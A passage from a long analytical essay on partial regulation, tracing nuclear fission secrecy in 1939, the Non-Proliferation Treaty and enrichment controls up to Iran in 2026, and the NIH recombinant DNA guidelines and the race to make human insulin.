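Unlike stem cell scientists, the physicists who studied nuclear fission in 1939 had something close to a single prize to win. In fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. If each split releases enough new neutrons, they can split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which can drive a power station or a bomb. A few physicists tried to keep this research from Nazi Germany by agreeing not to publish it. Thirty years later, governments drew up a treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and it now covers nearly every country.

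### One refusal in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying about chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard suggested in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions he had in mind at the time.

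News of fission, which German chemists had discovered in December 1938, reached Szilard in New York the next month. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep any fission work secret. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and replied, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might soon send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, saying that every nuclear laboratory was probably studying fission, but he did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks. In March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

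Fermi's and Szilard's teams at Columbia found the same thing that month. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then asked it to delay printing. Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. On 31 March Szilard's circle cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until they were clearly harmless. In the meantime, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

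The plan addressed the same fear of losing credit that Hill and Stein found among structural biologists, and it nearly worked. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington that had been studying neutrons from uranium. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that important results could stay secret but went along, and only the French had yet to agree.

Joliot replied that his opinion was "to publish now". He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees without the backing of Fermi or any leading American. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also seen an American press release that wrongly said the Washington group had already made the French team's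 discovery.

On 22 April the French published an article estimating that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The article prompted a British physicist to warn his government and three German physicists to write to theirs, and it may have encouraged Soviet scientists to do the same. Columbia gave up on secrecy and released its own papers.

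Weart concludes that the effort "failed disastrously" after nearly succeeding. How much the failure mattered is less clear. Newspapers had already written about uranium explosions, and Germany had the chemists who discovered fission, so a pact might have delayed the official programmes by only a few months. Publication also helped both sides by setting off British as well as German research.

The episode shows why partial coverage works so badly for secrets. In the worked example of five developers with independent accidents, regulating four of them removed most of the risk. But if four laboratories keep a secret and a fifth publishes it, the first four have achieved almost nothing and have little reason to keep withholding their results, as Fermi argued when the first French paper appeared.

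### Control through the journals

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but those in the United States did not. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. He also asked a government committee to consider paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they still had to build their reputations. The committee did almost nothing, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

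In spring 1940, Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor might use graphite, a form of carbon, to slow them down. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but agreed after a senior colleague made the same request. That spring at Princeton, Louis Turner worked out that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element suitable for bombs, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay his paper as well.

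Then, in June, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process Turner had predicted, without having seen its connection to fission. A system that relied on scientists to recognise the danger in their own work was bound to miss such cases.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a better way to restrict publication on fission. He asked journal editors to send papers on the subject to his committee before printing them. The committee passed harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a limited group, promising that they would eventually be published with their original dates. Within a few weeks, the arrangement covered all American research on fission. Breit needed the cooperation of a few editors rather than every physicist, and the fall of France had changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told him he would have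 opposed the idea six months earlier.

Weart lists the main discoveries that led to the bomb:

| Discovery | Date | Where | Published at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | March 1939 | United States, France | Yes |
| A reactor can work if a suitable material slows the neutrons | June 1939 to February 1940 | United States, France, Germany, Soviet Union | No |
| Carbon is such a material | Spring 1940 | United States | No |
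| A reactor can make plutonium | Spring 1940 | United States | No |
| A country can separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb | Spring 1940 | Britain | No |

Physicists in four countries independently worked out how a reactor could work, so secrecy could not have kept that idea from Germany for long. Secrecy would not have protected the plutonium route either, because in July 1940 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker independently suggested using a reactor to make a new explosive element.

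Withholding Fermi's graphite measurement looks like the best case for secrecy. German physicists concluded in 1941 that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that Fermi's figure, had they seen it, might have corrected this error and conceivably changed the course of the war.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) makes this much less likely. Its simulation of the German experiment with modern data showed that the German measurement of the graphite was only about 20% too high. The error came from an incorrect value, which Fermi also used, for another property of carbon. The bigger problem was that the graphite contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, a strong neutron absorber, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 in the American samples. Heating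 could not remove the boron.

A German physicist soon detected it, and the army's review in February 1942 took it into account but still rejected graphite because it was "practically impossible to produce carbon with a higher degree of purity". Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940, and it needed its other coke for steel. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and had the authority to take over a manufacturer's production. The Germans might have learned from Fermi's figure that better graphite was worth looking for, but they would still have had no practical way to make it.

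### What the silence gave away

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American, British and German journals no longer mentioned fission. According to Physics Today's *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, he correctly inferred from this censorship that scientists in those countries were working on fission in secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

Flerov's letter may not have made much difference. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought only that it "may have played some role". Soviet intelligence already knew more than Flerov did. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports the historian David Holloway's finding that a spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Another spy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, later sent a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Breit's system covered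 journals and could not stop spies from passing on secrets.

Stalin approved a bomb project in late 1942 but made it a priority only after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, about four years after the first American one. According to a New York Review of Books review of Holloway's history, Soviet scientists benefited from knowing that a bomb was possible and from the Smyth Report, which the American government had published.

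The hydrogen bomb is a better test of how much the Soviet Union depended on stolen secrets. Holloway found no sign of useful leaks about it, and the early American ideas that Fuchs passed on were misleading. Even so, Soviet scientists tested a design similar to the American one in November 1955, three years after the United States. So a determined rival with good scientists was only a few years behind, whether or not it had stolen designs.

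### Whom the treaty binds

The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946. Stalin suspected a scheme to preserve the American monopoly and would not accept a control commission without vetoes. By 1963 the Soviet Union, Britain and France also had nuclear weapons. In March of that year, President John F. Kennedy warned that the four nuclear powers might become 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975.

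The actual number of nuclear powers was about six in 1970 and seven in 1975, and it is nine now. This does not show that the treaty worked, because Kennedy was describing what might happen if governments failed to act, and he had a reason to make it sound alarming. The treaty also took effect only in 1970, so it can hardly explain why there were fewer than ten nuclear powers that year.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, has 191 parties according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). That count includes North Korea, whose withdrawal remains in dispute. The treaty divides the world as follows:

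| Group | States | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised nuclear-weapon states | United States, Russia, Britain, France, China | Not to help others get nuclear weapons, and to pursue disarmament |
| Non-nuclear-weapon states | About 185 | Not to acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept inspections |
| States that never joined | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan | None |
| State that announced its withdrawal | North Korea, in 2003 | None, by its own account |

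The NPT is therefore a partial rule that exempts the states furthest ahead. The others gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear power and a promise of disarmament. Many of them thought this unfair. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. The treaty also did little to restrain the nuclear powers at first. They had fewer than 40,000 warheads when it took effect and more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s. The number fell only after the superpowers made separate agreements and the Cold War ended.

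Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the accounts and use seals and cameras to watch for diversion. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* suggests that whether such an agreement is viable depends on whether inspectors can detect a serious violation, how soon they do and how other states respond. Inspectors checking declared sites can easily miss a secret one. They failed to uncover Iraq's weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then sought wider powers, but each state can choose whether to accept them.

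According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But North Korea separated plutonium while it was a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A member can get close to a weapon while inside the treaty and then leave with three months' notice.

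### Materials, suppliers and centrifuges

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls the production of fissile material the most difficult step in building a bomb. A country can make plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7% to around 90%. For a long time, the equipment for either method was a chokepoint, an input that every developer needs and few suppliers can provide.

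India exposed a gap in this control in 1974, when it exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would sell and under what conditions. Such controls can influence countries that never signed the treaty, because those countries also need to buy equipment. But the suppliers can also give up this influence, as they did in 2008 when they exempted India from their rule that a customer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection.

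Peaceful enrichment takes a country much closer to a bomb than the percentages suggest. Suppose that a plant discards waste containing 0.3% uranium-235, a typical figure. The standard formulas then give these amounts for 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium:

| Stage | Uranium needed | Share of the enrichment work done |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | 218 kg | 0% |
| Power station fuel, 4.5% | 21 kg | 69% |
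| Highly enriched, 60% | 1.5 kg | 98% |
| Weapons grade, 90% | 1 kg | 100% |

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is removing the bulk of the unwanted isotope at the start. The treaty lets members enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under inspection, so a member can do more than two thirds of that work without breaking any rule. Inspectors then have to notice quickly if the member switches to making weapons.

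Most enrichment plants use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate isotopes by weight. The design spread largely through people. Wood and colleagues describe how American agents intercepted the engineer Gernot Zippe in 1956, after the Soviet Union had released him. He agreed to repeat his Soviet centrifuge work at the University of Virginia, which led to new machines in the United States and Europe.

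In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked on European centrifuges for a Dutch contractor, took designs home and led Pakistan's enrichment programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Iran and Libya were members. A state outside the treaty had become a source of help for members that wanted to cheat, which does more damage than only running its own programme.

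In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that control over technology may already have failed. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and he concludes that nearly all states could now build one without foreign help or restricted materials. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and on declassified American and British government studies. According to MIT News, he found that today's controls would not have stopped past programmes. Centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect, so Kemp proposes focusing on why states want nuclear weapons.

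If he is right, many countries have no bomb because they don't want one or fear the consequences of trying. Libya is some evidence against him, because it had bought designs and parts from Khan but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Imperfect controls can also help, since a country that has to make everything itself will probably take longer, which may give others more time to notice.

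A cheaper method of enrichment could weaken the controls further, though this is hard to predict. In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, Acton describes an American programme to enrich uranium with lasers. Its operator abandoned the programme in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion. In 2006 General Electric bought the rights to an Australian laser process that the same operator had also abandoned.

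### Does membership restrain anyone?

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies that try to measure the treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members. Six found that members were less likely to seek or obtain nuclear weapons, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Weapons programmes are rare and secret, so changing the estimated start dates of a few can alter a study's conclusion.

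A larger problem is that countries choose whether to join. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 80 never want nuclear weapons, and all of them join the treaty. Of the 20 that might want weapons, ten join and ten stay out. Each of those 20 has a 6.65% chance of pursuing weapons in a given year, whether or not it is a member. The average chance is 6.65% for non-members and 0.74% for members, so the treaty appears to cut the risk by almost 90% even though it has not changed any country's behaviour.

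Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared similar cases in which one country was a member and the other was not. The estimated yearly chance of pursuing weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, a reduction of 83%.

This method can match countries only on characteristics that researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to look like one that doesn't. According to CSIS, such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result, but smaller ones could still account for part of the 83%. The study is good evidence that membership restrains some countries, but weaker evidence of how much.

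A country's motives can also change after it joins a treaty. A new government may regret its predecessor's promise but find it hard to leave, because expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. A treaty that attracted only countries with no interest in weapons could therefore still be useful decades later. For this reason, it helps to get developers to accept a rule before they have a strong reason to reject it.

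### Sanctions and protection

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of sanctions tends to deter countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes. After American laws made that threat credible in the late 1970s, the countries that still started programmes were mostly those willing to endure sanctions. Sanctions have been ineffective at halting those programmes. Their poor reputation rests on such failures, including North Korea, and is misleading because it overlooks the countries that were deterred.

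Studies of how regulated actors respond to penalties can go wrong in the same way, because a penalty that works well is applied mainly to the actors it could not deter.

Threats also need a credible promise that sanctions will end if the country complies. Miller (2019) recommends that relief be prompt and meaningful, and not be withheld over unrelated disputes. This can be difficult, as the 2015 agreement with Iran shows. Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment in return for relief, but President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%. A contributor to a review in ISSF, a forum on security studies, saw the withdrawal as a sign of how tempting it is to abandon another party's commitments.

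Security guarantees reduce the motive to build a bomb. A country under American protection has less need for its own bomb and more to lose by building one. South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s after the United States withdrew some of its troops. It gave up the effort later in the decade, when the United States threatened the wider relationship. It is hard to say whether protection or pressure mattered more in that case.

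The superpowers also pressed their own allies to sign the treaty and rewarded some for doing so. In a 2015 article, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman called this collusion. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but both preferred that few other states have nuclear weapons. On this account, the treaty worked largely because two powerful states wanted it to.

### Iran and the 2026 review conference

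Iran has been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, so its case concerns whether a state bound by the treaty will remain so. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA had estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), inspectors have not been able to verify that stockpile or visit the bombed sites since the attack. In September 2026 they inspected the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel and is a much smaller proliferation concern.

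The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. At the 2026 conference, which ended in May, the United States insisted on a passage faulting Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the final draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that this was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. Russia had blocked agreement at the previous conference over Ukraine, and the United States had blocked it at the one before that over the Middle East. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, writes that even a "very modest" text failed, although countries still expressed strong support for the treaty. The failures are a sign of strain, but members are still bound by the treaty because its obligations don't depend on these documents.

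The dispute worsened in the autumn. On 9 September the IAEA voted to refer Iran to the United Nations Security Council for breaching its obligations, and on 12 November a powerful Iranian clerical body called for a review of whether to leave the treaty, as 刁 and 沙达提 (2026) reported in *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss new inspections while Trump was threatening further attacks, but would resume its obligations when conditions allowed. Iran had not left the treaty by 23 November, but members of parliament had registered bills to withdraw by then, according to Церковный (2026) in *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении*.

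Force probably delayed Iran's programme, but it also left inspectors knowing much less about it. Worse, other governments may conclude that a bomb protects them better than the treaty does. Iran signed the treaty and was attacked, partly by Israel, which has nuclear weapons and never signed. North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not suffered anything similar. Governments could also conclude that it is safer to stay well short of being able to build a bomb. Both conclusions are plausible, and it is too early to know which one other countries will act on.

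### Why so many states accepted the rule

Wide coverage was possible partly because nuclear weapons need materials that inspectors can weigh and suppliers can withhold. The physicists of 1939 were trying to control ideas, which anyone could copy once one group had published them. Advanced computer chips are perhaps the closest equivalent in AI to nuclear materials.

It also helped that most countries were not racing to be first. The United States had won that race in 1945, and a later bomb was useful mainly for deterring enemies or gaining status, so a country could do without one as long as its neighbours did too. Argentina, which had scorned the treaty, and its rival Brazil both had nuclear programmes that worried other countries. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other, and both joined the treaty later that decade. Mutual restraint would have been much harder to arrange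 if the first to finish had gained a lasting advantage over the other.

Rule-makers also had time to act. A weapons programme usually takes years, which gives inspectors a chance to find it and other governments a chance to respond with threats or offers. Inspections would be far less useful if a country could finish in weeks, and Iran's uranium enriched to 60% is alarming because so little work remains to bring it to weapons grade.

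Finally, the negotiators did not try to disarm the five states that already had nuclear weapons, and without that exemption those states would almost certainly have refused to join. Two of them then became the treaty's main enforcers. But the exemption left the most dangerous arsenals in place, and many of the treaty's members still consider it unjust.

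## Genetic engineering and rules tied to public funding

In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the danger. Their colleagues agreed, whereas Szilard had failed to get such an agreement from a handful of physics laboratories in 1939. Government rules followed, but they applied only to scientists who took public money, and within two years some of those scientists were competing with a private company for a valuable prize.

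### A pause that held

The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by splicing together genetic material from different organisms. By 1973 researchers in California could put foreign genes into bacteria, which then copied the genes. Some of their colleagues worried because the bacterium they used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread.

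*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee had no power to enforce the request, but *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (Cook-Deegan) reports no known violation.

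The request was much easier to accept than Szilard's. Scientists could continue most of their work and publish all of it, and they could expect the pause to end because the committee had also called for an international conference. The request also came from the leaders of the field, including Berg and four other past or future Nobel laureates.

The conference met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, 60 of them from outside the United States. On the third evening a lawyer described how courts might hold them liable for accidents. Fredrickson writes that this strengthened their resolve to finish the job themselves. The next day they voted to replace the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments suspected of being more dangerous. Only four or five people voted against.

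Within a day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines, issued in June 1976, graded laboratories from P1, which needed little more than ordinary good practice, to P4, which needed the precautions of a military germ-warfare laboratory. Researchers also had to use a certified vector, the piece of DNA that carries a new gene into a bacterium.

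At first the guidelines bound only research that the NIH funded (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Other federal agencies soon imposed them on their own grantees, but companies using private money did not have to follow them. Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, wanted wider coverage. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalls that a committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a new law could bind everyone. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and none passed.

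### Three teams and one hormone

Diabetics at the time injected insulin from cattle and pigs. Human insulin made by bacteria would be the first important commercial product of genetic engineering, and three teams led the attempt to produce it. Stern (1995) compares them in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*.

| | Harvard | University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) | Genentech |
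|---|---|---|---|
| Money for the work on human insulin | Biogen, a new biotechnology company | Eli Lilly, a drug company | Venture capital |
| Source of the gene | Copied from living cells | Copied from living cells | Built from chemicals |
| Did the guidelines restrict the work? | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Site of the work on human genes | A military research centre in England | A Lilly site in France | A rented warehouse near San Francisco and a hospital near Los Angeles |
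| Result by autumn 1978 | Rat insulin, but no human insulin | A copied rat gene, but no human insulin | Human insulin on 24 August |

According to Stern, the two university teams still had to meet the NIH's standards even with private money. Genentech avoided those standards mainly by using synthetic DNA. The guidelines did not cover experiments with synthetic DNA, even when the finished gene gave a bacterium the same instructions as a natural one.

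The UCSF team was the first to break the rules. In January 1977 the NIH's advisory committee approved a new vector called pBR322, but nobody could use it until the director had certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, apparently did not know that approval and certification were separate steps, and he began using the vector to copy the rat insulin gene. According to Cook-Deegan, Ullrich learned of the problem at a laboratory meeting on 4 February but confirmed on 2 March that the experiment had worked. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. After the NIH certified another vector in April, he repeated the work with it, and the team announced its success on 23 May without mentioning the first attempt.

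The rule therefore delayed UCSF by less than three months. It did not make the work safer in this instance, because the replacement vector was less safe than pBR322, which the NIH certified in July. *Science* magazine revealed the breach that September. Cook-Deegan thinks the news might have led to a law if it had come out in the spring, when Congress was considering much stricter controls. Such a law could have tightened the rules for every laboratory in the country.

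The episode also came up in court when the university later sued Lilly for infringing its insulin patent. A trial judge ruled in 1995 that the university scientists' account of the vectors made the patent unenforceable, but an appeals court reversed that part of the ruling in 1997.

Harvard lost time in a different way. Work with rat genes required a P3 laboratory, one level below the strictest. Harvard had none until the end of October 1978, so its team, led by Walter Gilbert, spent about a year working in one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to Gil's *A Scientific Race*, published in the student newspaper that November. Work with human genes required P4, the strictest level, which almost no civilian laboratory could offer. Biogen arranged for four of the Harvard researchers to spend a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre. Their starting material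 had become contaminated while they were preparing to travel, and they discovered this too late to start again before the month ended.

Ullrich also had a setback. Lilly sent him to France, where the containment rules were slightly looser, but his material was contaminated on the journey. He was already quarrelling with the head of his laboratory, and while in France he decided to join Genentech.

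Genentech, meanwhile, had needed no special laboratory. Herbert Boyer, a UCSF biochemist, had founded it in 1976 with the investor Bob Swanson. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Boyer chose synthetic genes to avoid the NIH rules and the need for a P4 laboratory. Genentech's chemists practised on somatostatin, a simpler hormone, and had bacteria making it by August 1977. They had asked the NIH to fund that project too, but it had refused. In general, a funder has no control over a project it declines to fund, though the refusal mattered less in this case because synthetic DNA was exempt.

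### Did the rules decide the race?

*The New Insulin*, in Invention & Technology, says that "more extensive legal restrictions" hampered Harvard. They clearly did, but Genentech's win has several other explanations.

Stern emphasises Genentech's focus. The company would have gone bankrupt if its few projects had failed, while the university teams also had students to train and scientific questions to answer. Gilbert first gave a central part of the insulin work to a graduate student, who made little progress. After a more experienced researcher took over, the team produced rat insulin within six months. At UCSF, arguments over credit and patents led two of the best researchers to leave for Genentech. Genentech's scientists were losing time shipping material up and down California, so Swanson sent them to the chemists' laboratory near Los Angeles and told them to stay until they had finished.

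The universities also had good scientific reasons to avoid the exempt method of building genes from chemicals. A gene copied from a living cell can reveal how the cell controls it, which a synthetic gene cannot. Gilbert argued at the time that the synthetic approach suited only small genes such as insulin's. The approach was also risky, because an earlier team had needed nine years to build a gene and nobody could be sure that Genentech's chemists would cut this to weeks.

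The dates put a rough limit on how much difference the P4 requirement made. Gilbert's team at Harvard first got bacteria to make a form of rat insulin in July 1978, and Genentech's bacteria made human insulin on 24 August. Even with no restrictions on human genes, Gilbert's team would have had less than eight weeks to repeat its success with human material. Stern thinks that if the Porton Down trip had gone well, Harvard might have finished at roughly the same time as Genentech, though much further from a saleable product. He doubts that UCSF would have won in any case. These estimates may understate the effect of the rules, because without them Harvard might have had its own laboratory sooner or skipped the rat gene altogether. The rules probably deprived Harvard of a fair chance of a tie.

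By losing, the Harvard team missed a large commercial opportunity but suffered only a modest scientific setback. Genentech signed a royalty agreement with Lilly, whose synthetic insulin accounted for more than 60% of American insulin sales by the mid-1990s. But the Harvard team's paper on rat insulin became a standard reference, and the university got a broad patent on its technique.

The partial rule does not seem to have delayed the public's access to human insulin. It restricted one route, and Genentech, which was not bound by the rule, took another. In the race models, an unbound developer responds by taking more or less care on the same path, but Genentech took a different path that was arguably safer. One fear at Asilomar was that DNA from mammalian cells might carry hidden viruses, whereas a synthetic gene contains only what the chemist put there. An exemption like this can do good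 if the exempt method avoids the original danger, but it would defeat the rule's purpose if the method avoided only the rule's wording.

### Companies that complied without having to

Most companies followed the guidelines anyway, according to Johnson. Genentech and Lilly even submitted proposals for large-scale production to the NIH's advisory committee, which had no authority over them.

They had several reasons. Congress was considering bills to regulate everyone, and an accident or scandal at a private laboratory could have persuaded it to pass one. Review by the committee may also have saved time. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, a former committee member, notes Fredrickson's satisfaction that it helped prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory. Many of the scientists involved also worked in both universities and companies. Boyer, for example,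 kept his university laboratory, so a reputation for carelessness could have hurt him there.

According to *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, an official guide for patent applicants, no law allowed the government to impose the guidelines on a private laboratory that took no public money. The government instead offered to process recombinant DNA patents faster for applicants who certified that they complied. This was a clever incentive because a patent was a large part of what competitors stood to gain, but applicants could qualify by complying "either in whole or in part".

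Trade secrets were the main obstacle to voluntary review. The committee normally met in public, and the NIH had only limited power to protect confidential information. Companies that volunteered for review therefore risked revealing their secrets to competitors, and the committee had to decide when to meet in private.

Voluntary compliance was never severely tested, because the rules became much easier to follow just as companies began to need easier rules. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978 and twice more in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted research with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which scientists used in about 80% of recombinant DNA experiments. Companies might have been less cooperative if the guidelines had still required a P4 laboratory for work with human genes when the companies were building factories.

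### Why the rules loosened

The original guidelines were based on an overestimate of the danger. Fredrickson admits that the people who wrote them, mostly molecular biologists, had not properly consulted experts on infection, who thought it very unlikely that the laboratory strain could cause an epidemic. Specialists who met in 1977 supported that view. Scientists also learned that bacteria exchange genes with other organisms in nature, so the experiments were less novel than they had seemed. The first successes with medically useful genes turned attention from speculative risks to visible benefits.

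The guidelines changed much more slowly than people's opinions did. Fredrickson thought it was clear within six months that they needed revision, but they contained no procedure for it, and the first revision took two and a half years. The restrictions also slowed the collection of evidence, because they prohibited some of the experiments that would have shown how dangerous the work was.

By 1981 some of the people who had called for the pause wanted to abolish the rules. David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, proposed turning them into a voluntary code. The advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 to make the rules much weaker but keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

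The change in evidence seems enough to explain this retreat, since other industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time and the feared hazards have not appeared in the decades since. Fear of falling behind rivals not bound by the rules could also explain it, and scientists did complain about delays. Walters estimates that the episode set the field back by two or three years at most. That is a modest delay for the sake of caution about a risk nobody could measure, although two years would have decided a race like the one for insulin.

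### What makes scientists obey

Cook-Deegan wrote his study for a presidential commission that was considering a ban on human cloning. He found only two confirmed violations of the recombinant DNA guidelines, including the UCSF case. Scientists obeyed the guidelines at first because they thought the danger might be real, and later because they understood that the whole field could lose its freedom if someone broke them. They also risked losing their own public funding. Officials suspended the recombinant DNA grants of Charles Thomas, a Harvard Medical School scientist, for five months when they could not find one of his forms, although he turned out to have followed the safety rules.

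Cook-Deegan doubts that this obedience would have lasted under heavier or less flexible rules. He compares the pause to a caution flag in motor racing. Drivers hold their positions for a few laps under the flag, but they would not accept a permanent limit on their engines so calmly. Fredrickson's recollection that the voluntary agreements were already "losing their hold on the scientists" by the spring of 1976, little more than a year after Asilomar, supports the comparison.

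The other violation was deliberate. Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by adding working genes to patients' cells. A university ethics board spent more than a year considering his plan, partly because he resisted outside review that might have revealed his ideas to competitors. In July 1980, without waiting for its decision, he treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy. He used recombinant DNA after assuring both patients and the Israeli hospital that he would not. The board rejected his plan the day after he treated the second patient.

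American rules still applied to Cline's work abroad. The guidelines covered recombinant molecules made with federal money, wherever a scientist used them. Separate rules on human subjects covered everyone at an institution that had signed an agreement with the government, even for work done abroad with private funds. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to new funding applications.

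The weak point was detection, because the official system missed what competitors who knew the field well had noticed. Rumours spread among blood researchers for months, and Cline denied them when an NIH ethicist telephoned him. The *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October.

The Harvard team had also taken restricted work abroad, but it did so to comply with American rules, which required strict containment that Porton Down had. Ullrich went to France for slightly looser rules, and Cline left to avoid a refusal. A count of projects that moved abroad would include all three as leakage, although only Cline's broke the rules.

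Rules tied to funding are much less effective when private money is plentiful. For most of the period from 1974 to 1997, the American government refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation and most research on human embryos. The work continued in private clinics, which paid for it with patients' fees and donations. As Cook-Deegan recounts, a congressional agency concluded in 1988 that the refusal had removed the government's most direct way to influence the field. American stem cell scientists later made up for lost federal money in a similar way.

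Public funding has also become a less effective way to regulate medical research as a whole. Walters gives federal spending on it as $6.8 billion in 1986 and $13.4 billion in 1995. Industry's spending rose from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion over the same period, so the federal share of the two fell from 52% to 42%. The NIH guidelines had the advantage that nearly everyone who could do the work at the time depended on the government. The same kind of rule would have covered much less of the field 20 years later.

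### Pauses on dangerous virus research

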